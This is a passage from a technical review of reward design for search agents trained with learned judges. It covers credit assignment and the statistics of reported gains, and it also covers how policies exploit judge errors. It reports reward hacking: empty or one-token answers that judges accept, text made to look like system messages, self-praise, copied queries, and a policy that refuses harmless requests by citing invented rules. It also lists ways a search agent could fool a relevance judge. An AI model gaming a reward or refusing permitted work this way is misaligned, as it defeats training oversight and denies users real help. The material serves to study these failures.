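| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 29.2% | 26.8% | 28.0% |
| Xbench-DeepSearch | 40.9% | 39.6% | 37.5% |

The bonus raised the training reward, by about 0.2 with the larger weight, but Zhang and colleagues saw no significant difference in accuracy during training. All six benchmark scores were lower with the bonus than without it, so any effect it had was probably harmful.

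They suggest two explanations. Either the bonus goes to the whole attempt, so the search that found the entity gets no clear feedback, or the questions were easy enough for the outcome reward to teach most of the necessary skills. Their selection of questions supports the second explanation, because they kept questions that the model had answered correctly in one to three of four trial attempts. A model with a 25% success rate fails all eight attempts in a group only 10% of the time, so there were few all-failed groups in which the bonus could distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

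The larger weight also rewards a wrong answer almost as much as a right one if the agent found every entity. Suppose two of eight attempts answer correctly, three fail after finding every entity, and three fail without finding any. With the outcome reward alone, the advantages are +1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. With a weight of 0.9, they are +0.90 for a right answer, +0.68 for a wrong answer with all the entities, and −1.29 for a wrong answer with none. The update then reinforces wrong answers with all the entities about three quarters as strongly as right ones. The same happens if the reranker credits the agent with entities it never found.

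The reranker's errors are another possible explanation for the poor result. Zhang and colleagues preferred it to exact matching of names or web addresses because it gave more attempts a bonus. They don't compare its outputs with hand labels, so the extra bonuses could be for entities that exact matching missed or for false positives. A page that only mentions an entity in passing might still match a query consisting of the entity's name.

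### Crediting the single search

Huang and colleagues also tested a version that leaves the outcome reward unchanged and adds the evidence credit only to the words of the query that earned it. They compare the first searches of all the attempts in a group with each other, then the second searches, and so on. For the words in the query of search $t$, the advantage is

$$A_i^{\text{query}} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\,\frac{L_{it}}{|Q_{it}|}\,z(e_{it})$$

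Here $z(e_{it})$ is the evidence credit minus the mean for that step, divided by the standard deviation. $L_{it}$ is the length of the whole tool call, $|Q_{it}|$ is the length of the query inside it, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. All other words keep the outcome advantage.

Suppose all five attempts at a question fail, and only one of the five first searches finds new evidence. Huang and colleagues standardise with the sample standard deviation, which gives that search a credit of +1.79 and each of the others −0.45. If the query makes up half of the tool call, these are also the queries' advantages. The wrong answer that followed the good search gets an advantage of 0, but it would also get +1.79 if the bonus were part of the attempt's reward.

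Crediting single searches limits which words a wrong score affects, but it can strengthen the effect on those words. Suppose one of the five attempts reaches the correct answer after finding the evidence in its second search, and the judge wrongly accepts a useless first query in a failed attempt. If the score is added to the reward at a weight of 0.25, the failed attempt has an advantage of −0.09, so the update still mildly discourages the useless query. With credit for single searches, that query gets −0.45 for the outcome and +1.79 for the false credit, so the update encourages it with a total advantage of +1.34.

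The table compares the coverage results given earlier with those for two other signals. None of these signals comes from a learned judge. The average F1 over seven benchmarks was 51.25 with the outcome reward alone.

| Evidence signal | Added to the reward | Credited to the search |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Coverage with prerequisites | 52.82 | 52.96 |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 |

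Coverage with prerequisites gives credit for a piece of evidence only once the agent has the evidence for the steps before it. For example, one question asks which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. The agent's first search returned a passage identifying the monarch as Naratheinkha and another giving Narathu's dynasty, but not the passage that says Narathu was Naratheinkha's father. Plain coverage credits two of the three steps, but coverage with prerequisites credits only the first because the evidence for the second is missing.

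With the nearly error-free verdicts of the coverage signal, crediting single searches gained 4.8 points on the multi-step benchmarks and 1.2 on the others.

Even the annotated signal can reward a redundant search. One question was where the film historian Robert A. Rosenstone has been a professor since 1966. In its first search, the agent trained on coverage found a passage naming him and the California Institute of Technology, which was enough to answer. It then searched again and retrieved a second annotated passage with the same information. Coverage rose from 0.5 to 1, so the second search would also have earned credit during training.

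### Shuffled credit as a deliberately bad judge

Huang and colleagues ran a control that approximates a useless judge. They calculated the credits as usual, then shuffled them among attempts at the same question, within the same search step. The total credit stayed the same, but it often went to the wrong search.

Shuffling reduces the previous section's $J$ to zero. If one of five searches found evidence, shuffling gives each search the positive credit one time in five, whether or not it was the useful one. The average update from the evidence credit should then be zero, leaving only the outcome reward and some extra noise.

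| Credit for single searches | Coverage | Answer match |
|---|---|---|
| As earned | 54.34 | 53.51 |
| Shuffled among attempts | 52.22 | 50.39 |
| Only in tied groups | 52.07 | 51.32 |
| Only in groups with different outcomes | 54.02 | 52.07 |

Shuffling the credit lowered F1 by 2.12 points for coverage and 3.12 for answer match, and by 3.73 and 4.75 points on the multi-step benchmarks. This is good evidence that the credit helped because it went to the right searches. The agent scored slightly lower with shuffled answer match than with the outcome reward alone (50.39 compared with 51.25), and slightly higher with shuffled coverage. Huang and colleagues take the higher score as a sign that coverage keeps some of its benefit even when shuffled. A simpler explanation is that neither shuffled signal had an average effect and that separate training runs differ by about a point.

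In a check of 7,680 saved attempts, the two coverage signals differed in only 310, or 4%. Yet the agents that received credit for single searches ended up 1.38 points apart. Either those few attempts matter a great deal, or much of the gap is chance. Huang and colleagues report no repeated training runs that could settle this.

With 3,197 test questions, the standard error of a difference between two agents is at most about 1.3 points, and probably less because both answer the same questions. The 3.09-point gain from crediting coverage to single searches is more than twice that, and F1 rose on all seven benchmarks. The gains of about 1.4 points from adding a score to the reward are less certain, as is the further 1.70-point gain from crediting single searches instead. The team also used these benchmarks to make decisions during development, which may have favoured the versions that scored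 better on them.

Restricting the credit to tied groups lost most of the benefit with both answer match and coverage. A developer who distrusts the judge might prefer to leave tied groups out. With coverage, this lost less than the apparent variation between runs, but with answer match it lost 1.44 points.

### Paying only for right answers

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, pay a bonus for good steps only if the final answer is right. Let $A$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, let $F$ be 1 if the attempt follows the required format, and let $s$ be the share of steps that the judges approve. With the weights used in the main experiments, the reward is

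$$R = 0.8A + 0.2F + 0.4\,A\,F\,s$$

A wrong answer earns at most 0.2, and a right answer in the correct format earns between 1 and 1.4, so errors by the judges can't make a wrong answer score as high as a correctly formatted right one.

The judges in HiPRAG assess whether the agent needed to search, not whether the results were relevant. To check a search, HiPRAG has the agent's own model answer the query separately, without the search tool. If GPT-4.1 mini finds that this answer matches the conclusion the agent drew from its search, the search counts as unnecessary. For a step without a search, GPT-5 mini checks the agent's reasoning and conclusion for errors. If it finds one, the step counts as a missed search.

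In six comparisons with different models and training algorithms, the bonus raised average accuracy by 4.8 to 11.2 points. An answer counted as right if it contained the reference string. The largest gain is partly due to a weak baseline. That 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.3% without the bonus, while a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 59.3%. Still, six gains of at least 4.8 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

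Wu and colleagues also varied the bonus for the 3-billion-parameter model:

| Bonus | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| For avoiding unnecessary searches | 58.8% |
| For avoiding missed searches | 63.3% |
| For both, weight 0.2 | 59.6% |
| For both, weight 0.4 | 64.1% |
| For both, weight 0.6 | 62.5% |

Most of the gain came from checking the facts in steps where the agent did not search. Checking the searches, which is closer to what a relevance judge does, gave no improvement on its own. All these versions give the bonus only for right answers, so comparing them doesn't show how much that condition contributes.

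Under this condition, the judge's errors can still affect training in one kind of group, where all five attempts answer correctly in the right format. Their rewards then differ only in the bonus, and GRPO magnifies this difference. If one attempt earns a slightly larger bonus than the other four, which are tied, it gets an advantage of +1.79, the same as if it were the only correct attempt of the five. A wrong verdict can therefore reinforce poor search habits on easy questions, but only in attempts that reached the right answer.

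### Dividing the outcome advantage

*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents CW-GRPO, which calculates the ordinary outcome advantage without adding the judge's score to the reward, then uses the judge to divide that advantage among the searches of each successful attempt.

A general language model, GPT-oss-120B, reads the attempt up to each search and returns two yes-or-no verdicts. The relevance verdict $u_t$ is 1 if the search returned relevant information that the agent didn't already have. The reasoning verdict $v_t$ is 1 if the evidence found so far supports the agent's reasoning and the query seeks something useful. Their product $p_t = u_t v_t$ is 1 only if both verdicts are 1. On 97 searches, the model agreed with a human annotator about 95% of the time.

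For a successful attempt with $n$ searches, the weight and advantage of search $t$ are

$$c_t = \frac{e^{\alpha p_t}}{\sum_{s=1}^{n} e^{\alpha p_s}}, \qquad A_t = A^{\text{outcome}}\, n\, c_t$$

The parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly the verdicts affect the division of credit among searches. At 0, the method is ordinary GRPO. In the main experiments $\alpha$ is infinite, so the accepted searches share all the credit equally and the rejected ones get none. If the judge rejects every search, all of them get the ordinary advantage. The final answer always keeps the outcome advantage, as does every search in a failed attempt.

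For example, the successful attempt at the perfume question included three searches, the last of which was unnecessary. The other three attempts in its group failed, so its outcome advantage is +1.73.

| Verdicts | Finds Spears | Finds McComb | Looks up McComb's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Correct: yes, yes, no | +2.60 | +2.60 | 0 |
| False positive: yes, yes, yes | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
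| False negative: no, yes, no | 0 | +5.20 | 0 |

The false positive turns the update back into ordinary GRPO, so here it only removes the judge's benefit. The false negative does more damage because it removes all the credit from the search that identified the singer and triples the credit for the next search, which the agent could not have made without her name.

The outcome advantage sets the sign of every update because the weights are never negative. In each successful attempt the weights also sum to 1, so the average advantage of its searches stays at +1.73 whatever the verdicts are. In a failed attempt the method doesn't use the verdicts, so the advantage stays at −0.58 even if the judge accepts every useless search. An agent therefore can't raise the advantage of a failed attempt by misleading the judge, though it could if the score were part of the reward.

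However, consistent errors can reinforce useless searches. Suppose half the attempts in a group succeed, so the outcome advantages are +1 and −1, and a useless kind of search appears equally often in successful and failed attempts. Under ordinary GRPO, its average advantage is 0. Now suppose each successful attempt contains three searches, and the judge always accepts the useless one and one of the other two. The useless search's advantage rises to +1.5 in successful attempts and stays at −1 in failed ones. Its average is then +0.25, so training slowly reinforces it.

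Consistent false negatives can train the agent to avoid useful searches. Suppose 75% of the attempts containing a certain kind of helpful search succeed. In groups where half the attempts succeed, that search's average advantage under ordinary GRPO is 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5. If the judge always rejects it but accepts some other search in each attempt, the rejected search gets an advantage of 0 in successful attempts and −1 in failed ones, which averages to −0.25. An answer-based judge that rejects first-step evidence would make this error regularly.

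### Whether the gain exceeds chance

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 400 questions that a 72-billion-parameter model had failed to answer. Each agent answered every question four times, and the table shows the average share of exact matches.

| Training | 8B model | 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward, GRPO | 29.88 | 21.00 |
| Outcome reward, PPO | 30.19 | 21.06 |
| R3-RAG | 28.75 | 19.69 |
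| CW-GRPO | 31.38 | 22.31 |
| CW-GRPO, relevance verdict only | 28.56 | |
| CW-GRPO, reasoning verdict only | 29.19 | |

CW-GRPO scored 1.50 points higher than ordinary GRPO with the larger model and 1.31 points higher with the smaller one. The abstract reports these gains as 5.0% and 6.3%, which are relative to GRPO's scores. For the larger model, the gain is 24 more correct answers out of 1,600, and the published averages imply that 11 of these came from the 50 questions from Bamboogle.

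At an accuracy of 30%, the standard error for 400 questions with one answer each is 2.3 points. Averaging four answers per question can at best halve it, because the questions stay the same. A reasonable estimate of the standard error for the difference between two agents tested on the same questions is 1 to 2 points. A gain of 1.50 points does not clearly exceed this, even before allowing for variation between training runs. The similar gain with the smaller model adds some support but is not conclusive.

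The tests of $\alpha$ indicate how much scores vary between runs. The larger model scored 29.88 with $\alpha$ at 0, 29.69 at 1, 30.63 at 3, 30.50 at 5 and 31.38 at infinity. Wang and colleagues conclude that concentrating the credit helps, but 5 and infinity are almost the same rule. In the perfume example with correct verdicts, $\alpha = 5$ gives advantages of +2.59, +2.59 and +0.02, compared with +2.60, +2.60 and 0 at infinity. Yet the two runs differ by 0.88 points overall and by 8.5 points on Natural Questions. Chance therefore seems able to produce more than half of the reported gain.

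The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, raise further doubts. With either verdict alone, the larger model scored below ordinary GRPO. Using only the relevance verdict, the closest of these tests to a pure relevance judge, lowered the score by 1.32 points. Wang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the method needs both verdicts. That is possible, since a search can return useful evidence that the agent then misreads, but the differences are also small enough to be chance.

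R3-RAG adds rewards for document relevance to the outcome reward for a correct answer, and Wang and colleagues group it with PPO-based methods. At both model sizes, it scored about 1.4 points lower than PPO with the outcome reward alone. This result agrees with InfoAgent's but has the same statistical weakness.

The judge in CW-GRPO seldom changed the training update, which is one reason to expect only a small gain from the method. It gave no credit to about 14% of the searches in successful attempts, and when it accepts every search in an attempt, the update is the same as without a judge. Wang and colleagues report that training with the judge took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, compared with 8.8 hours on four for ordinary GRPO, which is about two thirds more GPU time.

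### What failed attempts could have taught

CW-GRPO gives no credit to searches in failed attempts, which prevents false credit but also withholds deserved credit. As under ordinary GRPO, the update still discourages a useful search in a failed attempt, and when all the attempts in a group fail, none of their searches gets any credit. All the attempts failed in most groups of the early Search-R1 run that *EviBack* examined, so neither CW-GRPO nor HiPRAG's bonus would have rewarded the searches that found evidence in those groups.

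Wang and colleagues argue that verdicts on failed attempts are too unreliable to use. A repeated search may look redundant when the agent is checking ambiguous evidence. A later search may fail only because the agent misread an earlier result. A sensible query may return nothing because the collection doesn't contain the fact. The only failure they consider reliably detectable is confusing two similar entities, as in the search for the wrong Kevin McCarthy.

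These are good reasons not to blame particular searches for a failure, but weaker reasons to withhold credit from a search that found something. Huang and colleagues gave such credit in failed attempts, and their agents improved. However, their signal came from annotations and rarely credited a useless search. Their results suggest that leaving out tied groups lowers performance by 0.3 to 1.4 points, but training without those groups still credited searches in failed attempts when another attempt in the group succeeded. CW-GRPO withholds this credit too, and none of these experiments measures the additional loss.

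Whether to count the judge's score only when the agent answers correctly depends on the judge's false positives and on how often the agent succeeds. If the agent answers many training questions correctly at least some of the time, this restriction loses little training signal and prevents the judge from rewarding failures. If nearly all attempts fail, it leaves almost no training signal. The developer then has to credit evidence in failed attempts, where false positives do the most harm, and needs a judge accurate enough for that use.

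## How an agent comes to exploit a judge's errors

An agent can learn to exploit a judge's error without having any information that a judge exists. The policy must first produce the pattern that the judge gets wrong, because an update can only reinforce behaviour that occurs in the sampled attempts. The judge must then accept the pattern, and the reward must be above the group's average for the update to make the pattern more frequent. The next batch then contains more examples of the pattern, and rewarding them makes it more frequent again.

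A serious flaw in a judge can therefore stay harmless if the policy never produces the behaviour that triggers it. Most experiments that follow this loop from start to finish use judges of answers. These are easier to exploit than judges of evidence relevance in one respect, because the policy writes the text they read.

### Empty answers that judges accept

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the failed training run that revealed the problem. The policy (the model being trained) answered reasoning questions, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared each answer with a reference answer. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). It had stopped solving the questions and wrote only phrases that introduce a solution, which the judge kept marking as correct.

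They then gave a range of judges ten responses without content: a blank space, punctuation marks and introductory phrases in several languages. The table shows how often each judge accepted them as correct answers to a mix of factual and common-sense questions.

| Judge | Average over ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
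| Omni-Judge, trained to check answers | 19.6% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| General-Verifier, trained to check answers | 4.6% | 26.7% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did much worse than the 7-billion-parameter one. Asking a judge to reason step by step, or taking the majority of several verdicts, did not reliably help. Removing the question from the judge's prompt reduced the problem substantially, but this suits only judges that have a reference answer for comparison.

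Retraining the judge worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on this mixture accepted none of the ten responses on the questions above and agreed closely with human verdicts (kappa of 0.90). A larger version still accepted single punctuation marks about 5% of the time on another set of questions. The method also requires developers to know which kind of empty answer to train against.

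### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

A judge often has several such flaws, and Lyu and colleagues tested which one a policy exploits first. They predicted that it would be the pattern with the highest exposure, the product of how often the policy produces the pattern and how often the judge accepts it. Since their policy wrote 256 responses per training step, they express exposure as the expected number of rewarded responses per step:

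$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times \text{propensity} \times \text{FPR}$$

In one run, the policy claimed special authority for its answer in 2.13% of responses, and the judge accepted such claims 61% of the time. The policy claimed without proof that its answer was provable in only 0.59% of responses, but the judge accepted this 90% of the time. The exposures are about 3.3 and 1.4, so the claim of authority was predicted to take over first despite its lower FPR, and it did.

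Lyu and colleagues trained a policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using the judge's verdict as the only reward. They studied 14 kinds of degenerate answer, including lone symbols, claims of correctness and text made to look like a system message. Before training, the policy produced only 19 such answers in a sample of 174,760 responses, so they had to make the patterns more common to study exploitation.

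The researchers varied how often the starting policy produced each degenerate pattern by briefly fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with degenerate ones. They made three versions of the policy, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. A pattern that a judge often accepts was therefore rare in one version and common in another, which let them separate the effect of how often the policy produced a pattern from the effect of how often the judge wrongly accepted it (the false-positive rate, or FPR).

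A run counted as exploited when wrong but accepted answers of one kind rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there for two evaluations in a row. The 36 main runs used seven judges.

| Runs | Number | With exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Four judges, hard problems | 12 | 7 |
| The same four judges, easy problems | 12 | 0 |
| Three further judges, hard problems | 9 | 5 |
| No planted patterns, hard problems | 3 | 0 |

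In all 12 runs where the policy exploited the judge's errors, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false positive rate in only 6 of these runs and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs, it had neither.

FPR alone does nearly as well as exposure at an easier task, predicting whether a policy exploits a pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for FPR and 84.7% for propensity. FPR is enough to rule out many patterns, because the judge hardly ever accepts them. Exposure is most useful for predicting which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit.

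Exposure also predicted when a pattern would take over. The fitted relation puts the takeover at about step 138 for an exposure of 2 and step 68 for an exposure of 4. The exploited patterns had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before they took over. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over in the main runs. That threshold probably reflects the length of training as well as the mechanism, because the same relation puts the takeover for an exposure of 1 at about step 280, close to the end of these runs.

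Lyu and colleagues ran two follow-up experiments and recorded their predictions before training. In one, they planted only two patterns, which together appeared in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose pairs for which exposure gave a different prediction from either FPR or propensity. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all six runs. In the other, a rule rejected one pattern in each of four runs, as a developer might after discovering a flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, and FPR in none. When the rule blocked the pattern that had originally been exploited first, exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later, with a different pattern.

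The prediction covers only the first takeover. Once a pattern fills most of the responses, the average reward is high, and another pattern can grow only if the judge accepts it even more often. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the one with the higher FPR later replaced the first. A policy can thus start by exploiting an error it often produces by chance, then switch to the one the judge accepts most often.

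### Hard problems and accurate judges

The untrained policy solved the hard problems 16.6% of the time on average, and the easy ones 76.1%. In seven of the twelve pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, the policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems. In no pair did it exploit the judge only on the easy ones. Patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread on the easy problems.

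The judges accepted the patterns equally often on both sets, but overall they accepted most responses to the easy problems and only about a fifth of those to the hard ones. By the advantage formula given earlier, an accepted exploit therefore had an advantage roughly 2.6 times as large on hard problems. The two sets also came partly from different collections of problems, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

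A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether policies would exploit it. R1-Distill-Verifier is a fine-tuned version of another judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. On ordinary answers, half of them right and half wrong, the fine-tuned judge was correct 97.9% of the time and the original 93.3%. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The starting policies were the same for both judges, but the more accurate judge accepted a lone symbol as the answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

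Three runs per judge are few, but *From accuracy to robustness*, a 2026 study of mathematical verifiers, had already found the same order for the same two judges. Another judge, xVerify, was 98.5% accurate and accepted almost none of the patterns, and no policy exploited it, so high accuracy isn't itself a risk factor. Ordinary answers don't contain these patterns, and a test on ordinary search results could miss a relevance judge's weaknesses for the same reason.

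The setup in these experiments differs greatly from that of search agents. Lyu and colleagues used one small policy, short mathematical answers and patterns they already knew to look for. In the main runs, planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and all 12 cases of exploitation began from only three starting policies. Some newer judges still make these errors. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone symbol on 84.7% of problems, though it accepted almost no other pattern, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems.

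Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem in a training run that had no planted answers, so policies can find such a flaw without help. That run doesn't show how often this happens.

### Patterns that spread alongside good answers

Lyu and colleagues controlled how often the policy produced a flaw, whereas Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a flaw into the reward in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on health questions and on writing tasks with detailed instructions, while Qwen3.5-27B scored each response against a rubric. A second judge added 0.5 to the score whenever a response contained a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. They recorded the two judges' scores separately, so they could see when the total kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell.

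This happened in six of the eight combinations of task and feature, all except blessings in the instruction tasks and the fixed format in the health questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model produced these two features too rarely in those tasks for the bonus to reinforce them, which is consistent with the role of propensity in the mathematics experiments.

In the other six, exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. To explain the range, Wang and colleagues compared how often each feature occurred in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps. They used the odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in good responses and below 1 if it is more common in bad ones. Exploitation began by step 116 for three features with ratios between 0.91 and 1.09, at step 301 for one with a ratio of 0.86, and only after step 450 for two with ratios of 0.53 and 0.57.

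The proposed explanation is that training on good answers also reinforces whatever tends to accompany them. A feature that accompanies bad answers has to grow despite this training. Six runs are too few to rule out other causes, such as differences in how common the features were at the start. If the explanation is right, a flaw that rewards reasonable behaviour is more dangerous than one that rewards nonsense, because the policy is more likely to find it through ordinary improvement.

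Once exploitation had begun, it seemed to grow faster when the model could produce the feature more easily. In five of the six runs, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The slower run was the one with the fixed format, which Qwen3-4B could follow only 66% of the time even when explicitly asked. It could produce each of the other three features at least 95% of the time.

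Exploiting the judge also damaged the skills that the training was meant to improve. The model that learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, compared with 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without the bonus. The model that learned to praise itself on health questions scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

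### Judges that reason before scoring

A natural remedy is a judge that writes out its reasoning before it scores. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared such judges with ones that return a score directly. A large reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 judges were trained on these scores. The smaller judges then supplied the rewards for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the reference judge evaluated the results.

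Every policy trained with a judge that didn't reason ended up exploiting it. The reward from that judge rose, in most cases to the maximum, while the reference judge's score eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

The reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem. The reference judge gave high scores to policies trained with those that had learned from its written reasoning. The table compares this result with each judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of responses, where 100 is perfect agreement.

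| Judge | Agreement with the reference | Reference judge's final verdict on the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | poor |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | poor |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | good |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | good |
| 8B, reasoning learned without copying | 86.0 | poor |

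Agreement did not predict the outcome. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement but still led to exploitation, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had lower agreement than both 14-billion-parameter judges.

Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that the apparent success was another kind of exploitation. The Llama-3.1-8B policy had learned to refuse harmless requests. It cited an invented rule against the request, then added text that looked like an outside assessment approving the refusal. For example, it refused to write an essay on personal habits, citing an invented policy against writing essays. It used this strategy in all 100 responses they inspected.

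The strategy also fooled other judges. Arena-Hard is a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model. On its creative-writing part, this policy scored 89.6%, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3. On its harder general requests, the policy scored 39.1%. Policies that started from the two Qwen models did not reach the same level.

The small judge may have inherited the reference judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, but that can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4.1 wasn't used in the training and also accepted the refusals. The reference judge still missed this trick after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to target it. Approval from a second, stronger judge is therefore weak evidence that a policy has improved, especially if nobody reads the responses.

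The reference judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before they climbed steeply. A short trial run of 300 steps, the length that Lyu and colleagues used, would have ended well before the steep climb.

### Queries copied from a job seeker's profile

The policy wrote answers in all these experiments, but in *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) it wrote search queries. The team at LinkedIn trained Qwen3-1.7B to turn a member's profile into a short query for finding jobs. A good query names the kind of work the person could do and leaves out details such as the current employer, which would narrow the results to jobs like the present one. The reward came from Qwen3-8B, which read the profile and the query and scored the query from 1 to 5. It never saw the search results, so it could not judge their relevance.

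The rubric in an early version didn't penalise copying, and the policy learned to copy text from the profile. Its queries grew to an average of 106 characters, compared with 14 to 18 for the other versions. A separate judge, Llama-3.3-70B, scored them at −0.65 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.60 for the model before reinforcement learning. Copying, like giving an empty answer, takes no skill, and the profile always provides text to copy.

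The team rewrote the rubric to penalise copying. They also tried a rule that gave the lowest reward to any query that repeated six consecutive tokens or a date range from the profile, without having the language model score it.

| Training method | Rule against copying | Training judge | Separate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 0.282 | 0.595 |
| GRPO | no | 0.374 | 0.559 |
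| GRPO | yes | 0.548 | 0.706 |
| RLOO | no | 0.525 | 0.688 |
| REINFORCE++ | no | 0.524 | 0.702 |
| PPO | no | 0.389 | 0.612 |

Without the rule, GRPO raised the training judge's score while the separate judge's score fell slightly. With the rule, GRPO did as well as two other methods that didn't need it. Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO is unusually sensitive to false rewards because it divides by the group's standard deviation. The RLOO result supports this explanation, because RLOO also compares four responses to the same profile but doesn't divide by their standard deviation.

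The query lengths cast some doubt on the explanation. GRPO's queries averaged 17.1 characters without the rule and 17.2 with it. A query with six copied words would normally be about twice as long, so few of the final queries can have contained that many. The rule may have affected training less directly, or the two runs may have differed by chance. The paper reports one result for each method, and its confidence intervals account for the choice of test profiles but not for variation between training runs.

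The training judge probably exaggerated the progress of GRPO with the rule, but by less than the 2.4-fold that Liu and colleagues describe. The gain was 0.27 on the training judge's scores and 0.11 on the separate judge's. But the separate judge had scored the starting model much higher, which left less room for improvement. As a share of the possible gain, the figures are 37% and 27%, a ratio of about 1.4. The separate judge also used a stricter rubric.

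Copying can also emerge without any error in the reward. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to rewrite search queries, using gold labels to score how well the search engine ranked the relevant documents. When they reproduced earlier methods of this kind, the models learned to return the original query unchanged. This was often a good choice, because on HotpotQA the original query scored 0.663 out of 1 and many rewrites scored lower, though the paper calls it reward hacking. The result does show that a policy easily learns to copy, so a judge that overrates repeated text would have many chances to reward it.

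### What a search agent can influence

A search agent can't write the documents it retrieves. If the judge reads only those documents, the agent can't influence it with empty answers, self-praise or refusals. The agent can still choose its queries, its tools and the number of searches, and in some designs it also writes a summary of what it found. Many of the judges described earlier, including those in SmartSearch and CW-GRPO, also read the agent's own text. An agent could try to influence these judges with its comments on the results, as the Llama policy did with comments on its refusals.

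A search agent probably meets the first condition for exploitation, that the policy produces the pattern, more easily than the policies in the mathematical experiments did. Degenerate answers made up about 0.01% of the untrained policy's responses in those experiments. Search agents ordinarily make repeated and unnecessary searches, and both occurred in the few trajectories that Jin and colleagues printed. If 5% of an agent's searches reuse the question's wording and return an irrelevant page full of the same words, and the judge accepts 40% of these pages, about five in 256 searches would receive an undeserved reward. That is above the lowest exposure that led to a takeover in the main runs of Lyu and colleagues. The comparison is only rough, because a search agent's reward usually also includes the outcome.

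Hard questions are also common in this setting because developers add evidence rewards mainly for questions the agent usually gets wrong. When every attempt in a group fails, the judge's scores alone determine the update, as they did in the mathematical experiments.

However, the search engine stands between the agent's action and the judge. The mathematical judges received a lone symbol exactly as the policy wrote it, but a query only makes certain pages more likely to appear. The reward for any pattern of queries is therefore less regular, which makes the pattern harder to learn. Which effect is larger will depend on how often the judge gives false positives on real search results for the query patterns a particular agent produces.

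None of these studies observed a search agent exploiting a learned relevance judge. The table lists ways an agent could do this and whether the evidence for each comes from observation or inference.

| What the agent controls | Possible exploit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the query | find pages that repeat the question's words | inferred from tests of fixed judges |
| Wording of the query | copy text that the judge likes into the query | observed with a judge of queries |
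| Aim of the query | ask something easy but useless, if the judge compares results with the query | inferred |
| Search operators | add them whether or not they help | observed greater use under a rule that paid for any operator; that the agent used them needlessly is inferred |
| Choice of sources | prefer long pages or pages with text aimed at judges | inferred from tests of fixed judges |
| Number of searches | search again to collect more verdicts | inferred; observed only that the number of searches responds to rewards |
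| Choice of tools | make calls and ignore the results | reported under rewards for format and answers |
| Summary of the evidence | list many possible answers | inferred |
| Comments on the evidence | tell the judge that the search succeeded | observed with judges of answers; inferred for searches |

An agent can exploit a judge with an easy but useless query even if the judge reads every page correctly. For example, an agent that has to find where the director of "Jaws" was born could search for the capital of France. The search engine would return a page that answers this query, and a judge that compares the page only with the query should accept it.

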